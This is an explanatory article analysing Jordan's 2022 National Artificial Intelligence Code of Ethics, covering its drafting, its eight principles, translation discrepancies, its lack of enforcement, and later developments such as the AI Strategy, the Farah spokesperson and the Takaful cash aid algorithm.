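# Jordan's National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics (2022)

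## How the Code was drafted and adopted, and whom it addresses

Jordan's National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics (the Code) sets out official principles for people and organisations that build, sell, run or use artificial intelligence. Jordan's cabinet, the Council of Ministers, approved it on 3 August 2022, and the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship (the Ministry) published it in Arabic and English. The Code contains eight principles, on subjects ranging from human dignity and privacy to energy use, along with rules for virtual environments and scientific research, a list of risks, and recommendations for encouraging compliance. It is soft law, meaning official guidance that carries no legal penalty of its own. The Arabic title uses the word *mithaq*, which translators also render as "charter", so press reports about Jordan's "National Charter" for AI ethics refer to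 the same document.

### The 2020 AI Policy

The Code began as part of a plan for economic growth. The Ministry's *Jordan Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2020) (the 2020 AI Policy) explained how the government meant to spread AI through health, education, energy, finance and other sectors. In Article 21, headed "National Charter on AI Ethics", the government introduced ethics largely to overcome reluctance to use AI. It listed poor accountability, unclear decision-making, injustice, and bias in data analysis as concerns that could slow adoption. It then required a National Ministerial Committee for AI, provided for in Article 14, to prepare a charter together with public bodies, companies, civil society organisations, universities and research institutes. The charter was to offer principles and guidelines on accountability, transparency, impartiality and privacy.

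In the Code, the Ministry paraphrases Article 21 as a requirement to set up "national regulatory frameworks" for the responsible use of AI. That phrase does not appear in Article 21, either in English or in the Arabic version, the Ministry's *السياسة الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2020). "Regulatory frameworks" suggests enforceable rules, but Article 21 provides only for principles and guidelines.

The English and Arabic versions of the Code also give different dates for the cabinet's approval of the 2020 AI Policy. Both cite Resolution No. 659, but the English dates it 20 February 2020 and the Arabic 20 December 2020. The December date is correct. Ammon News, in *Cabinet passes draft investment law, access-to-information protocols* (2020), reported on Sunday 20 December that the cabinet had passed the policy that day and ordered its circulation to government departments. The Ministry also dated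 the approval to December 2020 in a press statement a year later.

### The drafting committee

After the cabinet approved the policy, the Ministry held workshops with the Jordan Open Source Association (JOSA), a non-profit that promotes open technology and digital rights. AI specialists, lawyers and rights advocates discussed a charter's purpose and which principles it might include. The Ministry then formed and chaired a technical committee, which started work in mid-2021. The Ministry gave this chronology in a statement that Ammon News carried in *Ministry to draft national charter for ethics of artificial intelligence technology* (2021).

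The workshops continued after the committee was formed. Jordan News reported a series from 6 to 13 September, open to public and private institutions, universities and civil society. The report does not give the year, but only 2021 fits the order of events. Participants heard lectures on the principles the Ministry expected to include, so they seem to have been commenting on a list that already existed in outline. The Ministry undertook to analyse their suggestions and reflect them in the text.

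The Ministry described the committee's members as experts from the public and private sectors, civil society and academia, together with "interested parties". It named no individuals or organisations in either the Code or its notice of the public consultation. The Code's introduction lists "security authorities" among the bodies that cooperated in preparing it, but the Ministry's description of the committee does not mention them. Security officials may have sat on the committee as public-sector members, or they may have commented from outside. It would be useful to know which, because the Code includes a principle against intrusive monitoring of individuals. The Ministry has also not explained how its technical committee related to the ministerial committee that had received the task under Article 21, which the same minister heads.

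JOSA gave its own account at a session on 24 November 2021, while the drafting was still under way. *Let's Keep Artificial Intelligence on Our Agenda* (2021), by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which works on the legal environment for civil society, summarises the session. JOSA criticised the 2020 AI Policy for mentioning harm to freedoms, rights and dignity without taking a human rights approach, and for leaving the details to a future code of ethics. It had therefore proposed that representatives of civil society, academia and business sit on the committee beside government officials, and that human rights activists and IT professionals also take part.

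The committee's listed membership is much like that proposal, but JOSA shouldn't be given too much credit, since Article 21 already required cooperation with most of those groups. JOSA called the experience so far positive but admitted that it was difficult to involve civil society organisations, because few had the capacity to work on AI or technology policy. "Civil society" in the list of members may therefore mean a fairly small number of people.

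In its December 2021 statement, the Ministry said the committee was using AI tools to review international practice and identify principles that most countries share, partly to show how AI saves time and effort. The Ministry did not name the tools or the countries, so nobody outside the committee can judge how far software influenced the choice of principles. The statement came almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the tools may have done something much simpler than a modern chatbot would.

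### Consultation and cabinet approval

The Ministry announced the public consultation on LinkedIn on 9 February 2022, according to DataGuidance's *Ministry launches public consultation on draft National Code of Ethics for AI* (2022); another account dates the announcement to the following day. In its official notice, *MODEE presents the draft of the national charter on the ethics* (2022), the Ministry set a deadline of 1 March, which gave the public at most twenty days to respond. The Ministry would then take the text to the Council of Ministers.

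Access Partnership's *Jordan's Draft National Charter for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a consultancy alert, gives the fullest description of the draft. The draft already had the sections on the virtual environment and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds in which people act through digital figures), on research ethics, on the risks of non-compliance, and on ways to encourage compliance. It addressed almost exactly the same groups as the final text. So the Code's structure was in place before the consultation opened, including the metaverse rules, which now look like its most dated part.

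A summary of headings is not enough to show whether the consultation changed the wording of any principle, and no published comments on the draft, from JOSA or anyone else, have come to light. The papers on JOSA's publications page cover subjects such as open-source software and digital inclusion. JOSA also dealt with the Ministry more directly. In *JOSA*, Digital Rights Community's interview with the association's staff, programme officer Yara Alrafie said that the association had advised the Ministry on "guidelines and ethics for AI in Jordan". She did not say what the advice was, so it cannot be matched to particular clauses.

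The Code received final approval on 3 August 2022, according to Digital Watch's *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics of Jordan*. That was a Wednesday, which matches The Jordan Times' *Cabinet approves number of bylaws*. The article lists the charter last among the decisions of a Wednesday cabinet session under Prime Minister Bisher Khasawneh. The cabinet dealt with the other matters, which were ministry staffing, a military research centre and hazardous waste, through bylaws, which are binding secondary legislation in Jordan. It approved the Code as a charter and decided to send it to all ministries and public departments. Trends MENA's *Jordan approves charter for Artificial Intelligence ethics* added that the circulation was "for compliance". Neither The Jordan Times nor Trends MENA reported any instruction to private companies.

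### Legal references and aims

The Code opens with three legal references, which the Ministry presents as its authority for preparing the document.

- **Article 3(d) of the Telecommunications Law of 1995.** The Ministry cites this paragraph for its own duty to improve Jordan's competitive position in communications and information technology.
- **Article 61 of the government's 2018 policy for telecoms, IT and the post**, which the cabinet approved on 31 March 2019. In it the government recognises the importance of the IT sector, notes that Jordan already contributes to AI and other new technologies, and promises support for the sector's growth.
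- **Article 21 of the 2020 AI Policy**, the instruction to write a charter.

Only the first of these, the *Telecommunications Law No. (13) of 1995*, is a statute. Both houses of parliament passed it and King Hussein ratified it. The paragraph that the Ministry cites from it concerns the Ministry's job of promoting the industry. The other two are government policies. Together the three are enough to justify a ministry publishing guidance on AI, but they would be a weak basis for imposing duties on private parties, and the Ministry does not claim that they impose any. The Ministry also says the Code is in line with the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which member states adopted in November 2021.

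The stated aims similarly mix ethics with promotion. The main aim is to establish a common ethical base for developing and using AI, drawn from "human and religious values" and Jordanian society's customs and traditions. The Ministry also wants to raise awareness of the risks of irresponsible practice, and to leave room for innovation and the protection of intellectual property.

The principles should promote human rights, democratic values and diversity, among other things, but the Ministry does not rank these against religious values or custom. This leaves it unclear which should take priority when they conflict. Custom does not automatically take priority, though, because under one of the principles, developers should keep society's prevailing stereotypes and exclusionary practices out of AI.

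The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship also wanted to build public trust so that AI would be adopted. It wrote the Code partly to avoid "doubts" (the Arabic word, *makhawif*, is closer to "fears") that might hold back AI-based products. It also said it wanted Jordan to do better in international measurements of AI readiness. A project brochure on the Ministry's website later credited the Code and the national AI Strategy for 2023 to 2027 with raising Jordan from 80th place in 2021 to 63rd in 2022 in the Government AI Readiness Index, an annual ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights. That is plausible, since such an index probably rewards published strategies and ethical guidelines. But both documents appeared in the second half of 2022, so the change in rank cannot show how much either contributed. A better rank is also not evidence that any AI system became fairer or safer.

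### The definition of AI

The Code defines AI as the use of digital technology to create systems that can perform tasks that imitate human capabilities, analyse their surroundings and learn from errors over time. Such systems make predictions, give recommendations, support decisions, or take actions that affect "real or virtual environments with a degree of autonomy". The Ministry took most of this definition from Article 3 of the 2020 AI Policy. It replaced "human mental abilities" with the wider "human capabilities" and added support for decision-making, which extends the definition to software that only advises a human official.

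The English version mistakenly refers to tasks that "stimulate human capabilities". The Arabic verb means "simulate", the word Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship uses on its web page about AI. The mistake goes back to the English text of the 2020 AI Policy.

A second, more substantial discrepancy is that the English definition includes systems that "exhibit traits associated with the human mind", such as the ability to reason, and the Arabic has no such phrase. Under the English text, a company could argue that the Code doesn't cover its credit-scoring program because the program calculates and does not reason. That argument is much weaker under the Arabic text. The Arabic definition still mentions learning from errors, so a program that follows fixed, hand-written rules might fall outside it. A modern chatbot clearly falls within it, since its developers train it by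 repeatedly correcting its errors.

### Whom the Code addresses

The Ministry addressed the Code to practically everyone involved with AI. It covers individuals, public and private institutions, international and local organisations, and civil society organisations, whether inside or outside Jordan. They may be developers, users, operators, investors or partners, or take part in any other way, directly or indirectly.

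The Code has a broader scope than the 2020 AI Policy, which applies under its Article 11 to developers and providers of AI services in Jordan and to outside entities that work or provide services "for the benefit of the Kingdom". The Code adds users and investors and does not require a link to Jordan. Read literally, it addresses a Canadian who invests in a Korean AI company with no Jordanian customers. No government could enforce a rule that broad, but the breadth does little harm in a statement of whom the Ministry would like to persuade.

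The Code can address a party without binding it. Suppose a company in California, with no office, staff or property in Jordan, runs a chatbot that people in Amman use. The Code addresses the company as a developer and operator outside Jordan. It also addresses the company's investors, a student in Amman who asks the chatbot for help with an essay, and a hotel there that uses it to answer guests.

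Yet the Code creates no legal duties, so the California company could ignore every principle without breaching one. The Ministry encourages businesses to adopt the principles, but the hotel may also decline, even though it is within easy reach of Jordanian courts. Whether other Jordanian laws, such as those on personal data or crime, apply to either company depends on those laws and not on the Code.

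The Code could affect the California company indirectly if a Jordanian ministry wanted to use the same chatbot to answer citizens' questions. The cabinet sent the Code to ministries for compliance, and their officials answer to the cabinet. The ministry could therefore write some of the principles into its contract, for example by requiring a simple complaints procedure or human review of the chatbot's decisions. If the company signed, it would be bound by those contract terms, though not by the Code itself. In the 2020 AI Policy, the government describes itself as the country's largest driver and consumer of technological solutions, so procurement is probably the most practical way for the Code to influence a foreign company.

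## The eight principles and what each requires

Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship grouped the Code's 39 short points under eight principles. Few of the points name an actor. In Arabic, nearly all of them open with a verbal noun ("respecting", "not using", "working on"), with no subject and no equivalent of "must". Readers have to infer from the content whether a duty falls on a developer, an operator or a user.

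The opening words of each point also show how firm the duty is. In the Arabic, six points begin with "not", and three of these bans concern privacy. Another six begin with "working on", which requires effort but not completion. Three of these concern reliability, including the one about testing systems before release. The Ministry therefore imposed its firmest duties for personal data and fairly weak ones for engineering.

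### Humanity and society

Developers and operators should respect human rights, use AI for the benefit of society, and consider the economic, social, psychological and security effects of its widespread use. They should also make sure that AI causes no damage at any stage of development or use. The code's sentence on damage begins with "focusing on", so it is better read as an aim than as a strict rule, which would exclude most medical software and every self-driving car.

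The code bans using AI to manipulate people's consciousness or way of thinking, or to mislead them. The ban applies to users as well as developers, so it would cover a political campaign that used a chatbot to deceive voters. The Ministry didn't define manipulation, so it is hard to tell whether an advertisement tailored to a person's anxieties would count.

Human oversight has no principle of its own, but it appears here in a point about dignity. Under the Arabic text, nobody should have to submit to an AI decision without a right to human intervention. The English version mistakenly gives this right to the AI, in a warning against forcing people to submit to AI decisions "without granting AI the right of human intervention".

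Under the Code, an agency may use a program to decide, for example, applications for cash assistance, but it shouldn't hold a family to a rejection unless they can ask for a person to step in. The Code doesn't specify whether that person must have the power to overturn the decision, or must look at anything beyond the program's output. An official who approved every rejection without reading the file would arguably satisfy the wording. However, the Code does list blind reliance on AI, without interpreting its outputs in context, among the risks of ignoring the Code.

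Jordan took a stronger position on weapons in its 2025 comments to the United Nations on military AI, calling for full human control, with effective human supervision of decisions on the use of force at every stage of operation.

### Inclusiveness and justice

The Ministry defined bias as favouritism that AI systems produce. It traced bias to incomplete, mistaken or already biased data, and to the people who design or train a system, whose algorithms may reflect their own biases or those of a society with intolerance and institutional discrimination. Bias can enter when people build the system, collect data, prepare a dataset around certain features, or analyse data in a discriminatory way.

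A bank that trains a lending program on its own past decisions could run into all of these. If its loan officers rarely lent to women, the records will contain few women who repaid, and the program may score women too low. A designer could make this worse by giving heavy weight to unbroken employment, which counts against mothers who took time off.

The definition is weak where it refers to designers' "intended cognitive biases", because cognitive biases are mostly unintended. It doesn't clearly cover a designer who forgot about a group, unless the omission also left a gap in the data.

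This principle prohibits transferring society's negative stereotypes and racist or exclusionary practices to AI, but it only calls for efforts to make AI fair to every group. The English version refers to "ensuring no bias" in datasets, while the Arabic refers to taking care to avoid it. The Arabic wording is easier to comply with, since hardly any large dataset is free of bias.

AI should also be equally available to everyone, including marginalised groups and people with disabilities, in a simple and inexpensive form. The Ministry didn't say who should pay for this. Private developers have little reason to volunteer, so in practice the duty would probably fall on the government as a provider of services.

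### Privacy and data

Whoever holds the data has most of the duties here. They should follow the law at every step from collection to deletion, check that the data is accurate, complete and representative, and protect it. In the English version, one means of protection is "encoding", but the Arabic word, *tashfir*, normally means encryption in this context.

Under the Code, operators should not monitor individuals, or track their actions, data or characteristics, in a way that infringes their independence and fails to respect their private lives. This wording allows some monitoring. A shopping centre could presumably count its visitors, but using face recognition to track one visitor from shop to shop would be much harder to defend. The Code has no test for the cases in between and no separate rule for the security authorities that helped to prepare it.

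Under the consent rule, developers shouldn't obtain data illegally and without the consent of the data subject (the person the data is about), even if the data already exists in digital form. This affects scraping, the bulk copying of material from websites, because putting a photograph online doesn't in itself give others permission to take it. Developers also shouldn't use data for purposes the data subject did not authorise.

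The rule ends with an exception for whatever the applicable laws permit. An exception of this kind is necessary, since a hospital may have to report an infectious disease whether or not the patient agrees. But it also means that the protection the rule provides depends on other Jordanian laws. If a statute allows an agency to collect phone records without consent, the agency can do so and still comply with the Code. Jordan's data protection law was not yet in force when the cabinet approved the Code.

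The code states that nobody should use AI outputs to defame, blackmail or otherwise harm individuals, except as the data subjects have authorised through informed, prior and explicit consent. Read literally, this exception would allow people to consent to their own blackmail. The Arabic text contains the same exception, so it is not a translation error.

The consent exception probably comes from the rule on data use just before it. It makes some sense for "harm" in general, since an actor might agree to let a studio generate a scene that shows him as a thief. But it makes no sense for blackmail, because a victim who agrees under threat has not agreed freely, and the Ministry did not require consent to be free. The exception also fails when the data subject and the victim are different people. If a man lets a company clone his voice, and someone uses the clone to spread lies about his neighbour,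 the man has consented but the neighbour is harmed. Anyone adopting the Code would do well to leave this exception out.

### Transparency

Developers should explain in simple terms how their systems work, and match the explanation to the context and the consequences. Refusing a loan, for example, calls for more explanation than recommending a film. Developers should also work on providing dedicated channels where people can ask for the reasons behind a decision. People do not have to allege any harm to use them.

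The duty to disclose accuracy and error rates is more definite, and only data protection law limits it. The published figures should cover how inclusive the outputs are as well as how accurate, because an overall error rate can hide differences between groups.

A hypothetical program screens 1,000 job applicants, 900 from cities and 100 from villages, and misjudges 27 of the city applicants and 30 of the villagers. Its overall error rate is only 5.7%, but the rate is 3% for city applicants and 30% for villagers. The Ministry didn't explicitly ask for separate figures for each group, but it is hard to see how else a developer could show inclusiveness.

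Operators should also use monitoring tools to find and correct errors, and publish periodic reports about them, though the Code sets no interval. The remaining point merely encourages open-source models "that have a profound impact on people's lives". It is unclear in both English and Arabic whether the Ministry meant that influential models should be open, or only that open models deserve support when they are influential.

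### Responsibility and accountability

Here the Ministry did assign responsibility to the parties that develop or operate AI. They should commit to letting people complain easily, and should deal with complaints without delay. The English version garbles the sentence, so the parties seem to be committing to develop AI. It also lets "affected people" complain, whereas the Arabic refers to people who have suffered harm. The Arabic wording is narrower, since a rejected applicant who suspects a mistake may be unable to show harm.

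Developers and operators should also correct the negative effects of their systems, especially those that cause serious material or moral damage. "Moral" damage here means non-financial injury, such as distress or a ruined reputation. They should keep system logs, audit files and usage logs ("usage accounts" in the English text) so that people can trace what happened. The Ministry did not say how long to keep them, which is an awkward omission because a detailed usage log also records what individuals did.

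The most difficult passage in this principle is about who is accountable for damage. Accountability should rest with "the natural persons involved", not with the technical system, but developers and operators should also divide up their roles so that both "individuals and institutions" can be held to account.

In law, a natural person is a human being. Almasaeid (2026) explains in *The Extent of Recognizing Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* that under Articles 50 and 51 of Jordan's Civil Code, a company is a legal person with its own assets and the right to sue, but it needs a natural person to express its will. On a strict reading, then, if a company's program injures someone, the company would not be accountable for the damage, but its employees would be.

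The Ministry probably did not intend that. Alamawi (2024), in *Legal Aspects of Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Jordanian Legislation*, reads the passage as confirming that AI has no legal personality. He then treats AI systems as products, and under the consumer protection law he cites, a product's supplier may be a company. The drafters probably wanted mainly to stop businesses from blaming the machine, and the word "persons" would have been enough for that.

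Still, the phrase was deliberate. The Ministry's list of risks again mentions a failure to hold natural persons accountable, this time in virtual environments. Personal accountability also has some merit, since a manager who approves an unsafe release may not care much about a fine that the company pays. But if only individuals are accountable, the blame could fall on a junior engineer who had no power to stop the release and no money to compensate anyone. The two passages are compatible if the institution is responsible for the damage and individuals are responsible for their own part in it.

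The Code of Ethics treats accountability as an ethical matter and creates no liability, so Digital Watch goes too far when it summarises the Code as placing "legal responsibility" on humans. A court hearing a claim for damages would currently start from the Civil Code. In *Defect as a Basis for Liability of Artificial Intelligence Products*, Alamawi (2025) argues that AI systems fall under the Civil Code's rule for machinery, which makes whoever controls a machine liable without proof of fault, and that could be a company. Alamawi also recommends that Jordan put the accountability rules in the Code of Ethics into legislation, and repeats their reference to natural persons, so that wording could matter more in future.

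### Reliability

Reliability is mostly a matter for developers. They should follow best practice so that their systems are sound, secure and able to keep running. (The English asks for "sobriety", a mistranslation of the Arabic word for soundness.) They should also work on:

- documenting every stage of development
- testing systems against clear criteria before putting them on the market, then reviewing their performance periodically
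- building an automated internal monitor that raises an alert when a system's efficiency or outputs deteriorate.

These practices are sensible, but the developer can choose the criteria and run the tests without outside checks. The Code also doesn't require anyone to hold back a system that fails. A public body using the Code in a contract would have to add a pass mark and a consequence for missing it.

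Developers should also provide feedback channels that outsiders cannot manipulate. If a system learns from its users' ratings, for instance, a group could flood it with false ratings and distort its behaviour.

### Integrity and non-fakeness

This principle contains no rule against deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video), although its clumsy heading suggests one. The closest rules, which ban misleading people and using AI outputs for defamation or blackmail, come under other principles.

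The code bans distorting, falsifying or exaggerating the capabilities or benefits of AI. In the Arabic text, profit and reputation are the motives for such false claims. The English version instead bans claiming that AI techniques "aim to achieve profit and reputation", which would oddly prevent a company from admitting that it wants to make money. Under the Arabic wording, a start-up shouldn't try to attract investors by advertising a diagnostic program as better than doctors when it has no evidence for this. Researchers seeking prestige and officials promoting a government project could break the same rule.

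Under the other point, companies should avoid monopolising AI and dominating data, and should leave room for competition and innovation. This is more a matter of market policy than of integrity, and the point includes no measure of dominance. In December 2025, an official from Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship presented slides listing the Code's basic principles. The list had no integrity heading, although it included metaverse ethics and research ethics.

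### Environment and sustainability

Under the label "Green AI", developers and users should preserve a good environment for future generations and work on applying AI to the sustainable development goals. The English version omits "work on", which makes the second requirement sound firmer than it is.

They should also take care that AI does not use energy unnecessarily, and should make it more efficient to reduce its carbon emissions. The English version again has "ensuring" where the Arabic has "taking care". A developer could use a smaller model for a simple task, and an operator could run fewer idle servers. But nobody has to measure or publish energy use, and the people who pay for the electricity decide which use is unnecessary. The Ministry also didn't mention the water that data centres may use for cooling, which is surprising in a country as dry as Jordan.

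### The metaverse

The Ministry added ten points on virtual environments. Some extend the main principles: users should follow the same ethics as in the real world, and providers should offer access fairly and without monopoly. The Ministry also urged great caution about mental health, because it considered the existing research insufficient. Other points are more specific, and most would require action by the companies that run the platforms.

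Users should be able to leave at any time and from any place, and to control their personal data once the data protection law takes effect. People should also disclose whether a human or a machine controls an avatar, the digital figure that represents a participant. This rule is useful but should not be limited to avatars. The Code has no equivalent for ordinary chatbots, so someone who types a question to a shop's website is covered only by the general ban on misleading people.

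The last point calls for automated monitoring to keep children safe. It is the only point in the Code that mentions children, and it is in tension with the privacy principle. Software that looks for bullying or sexual approaches may have to analyse children's conversations, voices and movements, which people expect to keep private. It may also have to check everyone's age to find out who the children are. The Ministry set no limits on what the software may collect, who may see the results, or how long anyone may keep them.

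According to the legal news site JD Supra, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child holds in its *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* that digital surveillance of children should respect their right to privacy and should not be routine. Constant monitoring of every child would be hard to reconcile with that position. A platform could come closer to meeting it by scanning for a few serious dangers, deleting everything else immediately, and telling children and parents what it does.

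### Scientific research

Under the Code, researchers should follow the general ethics of science as well as the Code's principles. Before publishing their work or developing it further, they should also assess how it could affect human life and propose ways to limit its misuse, because AI is advancing quickly and may overtake human intelligence in some applications.

The eight points that follow are meant to explain how to do this, but they are mainly about making research reliable and repeatable. Researchers should use data that reflects real-world variation, work in multidisciplinary teams, disclose what hardware and software others would need, and provide tools for evaluating and updating a model after publication. They should make their source code and software available. For data, they need only state the terms on which other researchers can get access, so confidential records such as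 medical files can be protected.

The demand for open code has no such safeguard, and it can conflict with the risk assessment. Suppose a university team builds a model that predicts which chemicals are poisonous, and concludes that a violent group could use it to design a weapon. The Ministry listed weapons development by extremists among the dangers of unethical AI. The Code still calls for the team to release its source code, and doesn't specify whether a bad result in the assessment is a reason to withhold it. But assessing risks before publishing would have little purpose if a bad result couldn't justify withholding the code, so the team would have good grounds to do so.

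## What force the Code has and what has followed since 2022

The Code sets no penalties or deadlines and assigns no regulator to check compliance. In the Code's introduction, Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship argued that an ethical framework can influence people more than laws do, because it guides their conscience and governs their conduct "without coercion".

### The case for a code without penalties

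The Ministry expected the Code to work through awareness and what the English text calls "self-censorship". The Arabic phrase, *al-raqaba al-dhatiyya*, is closer to "self-monitoring". The idea is that people who understand what AI can do to others will check their own conduct.

The best argument for this approach is speed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), a report on cash aid in Jordan, the government first proposed a data protection law in 2014, and parliament was still considering the bill in June 2023. The Code took just over a year, from the committee's first work in mid-2021 to cabinet approval. A code can also cover conduct that a statute would handle badly, since a court would struggle to decide, for example, whether a developer had explained a program simply enough.

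The obvious objection to the Code is that its duties protect nobody because nobody enforces them. Appeals to conscience work best on people who would have behaved well anyway. A careless lender can save the money that a careful competitor spends on testing and complaints staff, and the Code gives no remedy to a customer whom the careless lender wrongly rejects.

The objection is right about remedies, but "nobody" goes too far. An engineer who wants to delay an unsafe release can at least cite an official document to a reluctant manager. The Ministry also doesn't seem to have relied on conscience alone. It noted in the Code's legal references that the UNESCO Recommendation calls on states to take legislative measures to put its principles into practice. In October 2022, two months after the cabinet approved the Code, the Ministry published *Jordan's Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation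 Plan* (the AI Strategy), where it listed "insufficient commitment to the ethics of artificial intelligence" as a threat to Jordan.

### What circulation adds for public bodies

Unlike companies, ministries and public departments received the Code from the cabinet for compliance. A minister who learns that a department bought a program without testing it can cite the cabinet decision and demand an explanation. This puts real pressure on departments, but it has little effect if the minister never asks, and the decision gives citizens no right to demand the same explanation.

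The Code doesn't require departments to report on their compliance, and when the cabinet approved it there was no obvious body to read such reports. In the AI Strategy, the Ministry listed the lack of a central government body to monitor and regulate AI research and development projects as a weakness. It listed a dedicated regulator for AI and data governance only as an opportunity. Circulating the Code therefore probably matters most in departments where an official already cares about the subject.

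### The Code's own compliance measures

The Code ends with eight recommendations for improving compliance. The Ministry recommended that schools, institutes and universities teach the principles, and that publications, seminars and public figures spread them. It asked public bodies to open up as much non-confidential data as possible. It also asked developers and researchers to identify the benefits and risks of their systems, and to use prototypes to show how they applied the Code.

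Under the Code, companies should adopt its principles internally, appoint an official to monitor compliance, and assess the risks of their systems. In return, they may advertise their adoption as a sign that their services are reliable. This could appeal to a small company that wants to sell to hospitals or banks. But nobody has to verify the claim, so a company could announce on its website that it has adopted the Code and change nothing else. This would break the Code's ban on exaggerating what AI can do only if the company also overstated what its product can do.

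The plan for awards and accreditation is better in this respect, because a specialised body would assess performance against approved standards. The Ministry cited the King Abdullah II Award for Excellence as a model and encouraged companies to seek accreditation from internationally recognised standards organisations. The instruction is to "create" awards in the English text, but to work on creating them in the Arabic.

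The Ministry also proposed channels through which it would receive complaints about AI ethics, assess the damage and take "appropriate measures". This is the closest the Code comes to enforcement. The Ministry did not say what the measures might be, how quickly it would answer, or whether it could give orders to a company or another ministry. The Code itself gives it no new power to give such orders.

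All eight are recommendations, so the Code doesn't prove that an award, a network of compliance officers or a complaints desk exists. The Ministry's later plans are a better guide to which recommendations it took up.

### The AI Strategy's projects on ethics

The AI Strategy covers 2023 to 2027 and contains 68 numbered projects. In its Arabic version, the Ministry described each on a card with a timetable, a responsible body and a measure of success. Three of them fall under the objective of a legal and regulatory environment for safe AI:

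| Project | Planned period | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing the Code to the public and encouraging institutions to adopt it | 2023–2024 | Number of media campaigns, workshops and seminars |
| A system to monitor compliance with AI ethics in the public and private sectors | 2025–2026 | Building the system and putting it into operation |
| Reviewing and updating laws and regulations that affect AI | 2025–2026 | Number of laws reviewed and number updated |

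The monitoring system would be the biggest change to the Code since 2022, because it would cover companies as well as public bodies. But its description only repeats its title. The Ministry didn't explain whether companies would report on themselves or be visited by inspectors, or what would happen to a company that did badly. The measures of success are also weak. For example, the Ministry could meet the target for the awareness project by holding workshops, even if no software developers attended them.

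The Ministry missed a better opportunity to encourage compliance with the Code in another part of the AI Strategy. It had suggested in the Code that companies adopting the principles might benefit from future privileges. Under the Strategy, the government planned to classify AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and then use the classification to grant tax relief, investment incentives and priority in government tenders. But the project cards don't mention compliance with the Code as a criterion. Adding it would give companies a financial reason to comply without any new penalty, provided that someone checked their claims.

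The Ministry relied on the Code in the AI Strategy's table of risks. It rated the misuse of AI and its negative impact on society as a high risk, and proposed to respond with early warning, oversight and adherence to the Code. A voluntary document seems unlikely to control such a risk, at least until the monitoring system works. The Ministry rated public distrust of AI decisions as a low risk, and in response wanted every program to include a way of interpreting and justifying its decisions. This largely repeats the Code's call for explainable and interpretable systems, though the Code lets the explanation vary with the context and the consequences.

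### Data protection and other rules

Privacy is the area of the Code that binding law now covers. The Ministry wrote parts of the Code in anticipation of a data protection law, and Jordan enacted one, the Personal Data Protection Law, in 2023. Many of the Code's privacy duties amount to following the applicable law, so the new law made them more substantial without changing their wording.

How much protection this gives people against the state is less certain. While the bill was before parliament, Human Rights Watch reported that Access Now, a digital rights group, had found major loopholes in it. Under the bill, the Minister of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship would chair the board that enforced the law, including against the government, and would appoint its members, with seats for security agencies. The Jordan Open Source Association, which had also taken part in the discussions on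 the Code, wanted the board to include members from non-governmental institutions. A minister who chairs the board has a conflict of interest, because the ministry also runs digital services.

An opinion article from June 2026 said Jordan still had no dedicated AI law. An official statement would be better evidence, but the article is consistent with the Ministry's timetable, which scheduled the review and updating of legislation for 2025 and 2026. None of the AI Strategy's three projects on law and ethics is a revision of the Code.

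The government has issued at least one narrower rule, a July 2026 circular restricting the use of AI on national emblems. Narrow rules are easier to apply than the Code's principles. An official can usually tell whether a picture contains an emblem and whether someone used AI to make it. Deciding whether a lender took enough care to avoid bias is much harder, and requires data that the lender may not want to share. However, a government would need a great many narrow rules to cover what the eight principles cover.

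### Farah and criticism in parliament

In early September 2026, the government launched a digital spokesperson named Farah, a virtual character built with AI, the news site Khaberni reported. Nofan Al-Ajarmeh, a constitutional expert and former minister, argued that the government is legally responsible for Farah's statements and actions, according to Saraya News (2026).

Al-Ajarmeh's position is more useful to the public than the Code's clause about "natural persons". If Farah gave a family the wrong deadline for a benefit, the family would want the government to correct the mistake and would gain little from learning which employee had configured the software. The Code's rule on disclosing whether a machine controls an avatar is also relevant, although the Ministry wrote it for the metaverse. The government followed the spirit of that rule by announcing that Farah was artificial.

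Dima Tahboub, a member of parliament, then criticised the government's handling of AI and digital transformation. Khaberni reported her comments in *«فرح» والـ68 مشروعًا .. طهبوب تفتح ملف الذكاء الاصطناعي الحكومي* (2026), whose headline mentions Farah and "the 68 projects". The AI Strategy also has 68 projects. It is more than halfway through its term, so parliament has good reason to ask what became of each project, including the monitoring system.

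### What the rankings can show

Jordan rose from 80th to 63rd in the Government AI Readiness Index, which the Ministry credited to the Code and the AI Strategy in its brochure *AI in Jordan*. Because the index also grew from 161 countries to 181, Jordan's relative position improved more than the change in rank suggests, from the middle of the list to roughly the top 35%.

The index measures how prepared a government is to use AI in public services, not how fairly it does so. In the AI Strategy, the Ministry set a target of improving Jordan's result by 20%, which would mean a score of about 53 if the baseline is the 2021 score of 44.38. This target gives the Ministry a reason to publish documents that raise the score, whether or not anyone follows them.

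The Global Index on Responsible AI is more relevant to the Code than the readiness ranking, because it assesses what countries do to make AI respect human rights. Its 2026 edition gave Jordan 40.46 points out of 100 and ranked it 49th of 135 countries. But a national score doesn't show whether a particular hospital or bank tests its software, which would require examining individual systems.

### Takaful: applying the Code to cash aid

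The most detailed public examination of such a system in Jordan concerns Takaful, a cash aid programme that the government launched in May 2019 with World Bank support. The National Aid Fund (the Fund), the government's social protection agency, runs the programme. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

According to Human Rights Watch, the Fund first checks applicants' basic eligibility, including whether the applicant is a Jordanian citizen and the household lives below the official poverty line. An algorithm then estimates each household's income and wealth from 57 weighted indicators, such as family size, housing, illness, cars, and electricity and water use, and ranks the households. The Fund enrols those ranked poorest first until the places run out. Much of the data comes from a registry linked to 37 government agencies. Successful families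 receive 40 to 136 dinars a month (about $56 to $192).

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 36 of them with people or families who had applied for Takaful, and analysed posts in two Facebook groups. The interviews and posts are good evidence of how the system can fail people, but not of how often it does. The organisation judged Takaful by human rights standards rather than by the Code, which the cabinet approved partway through the research.

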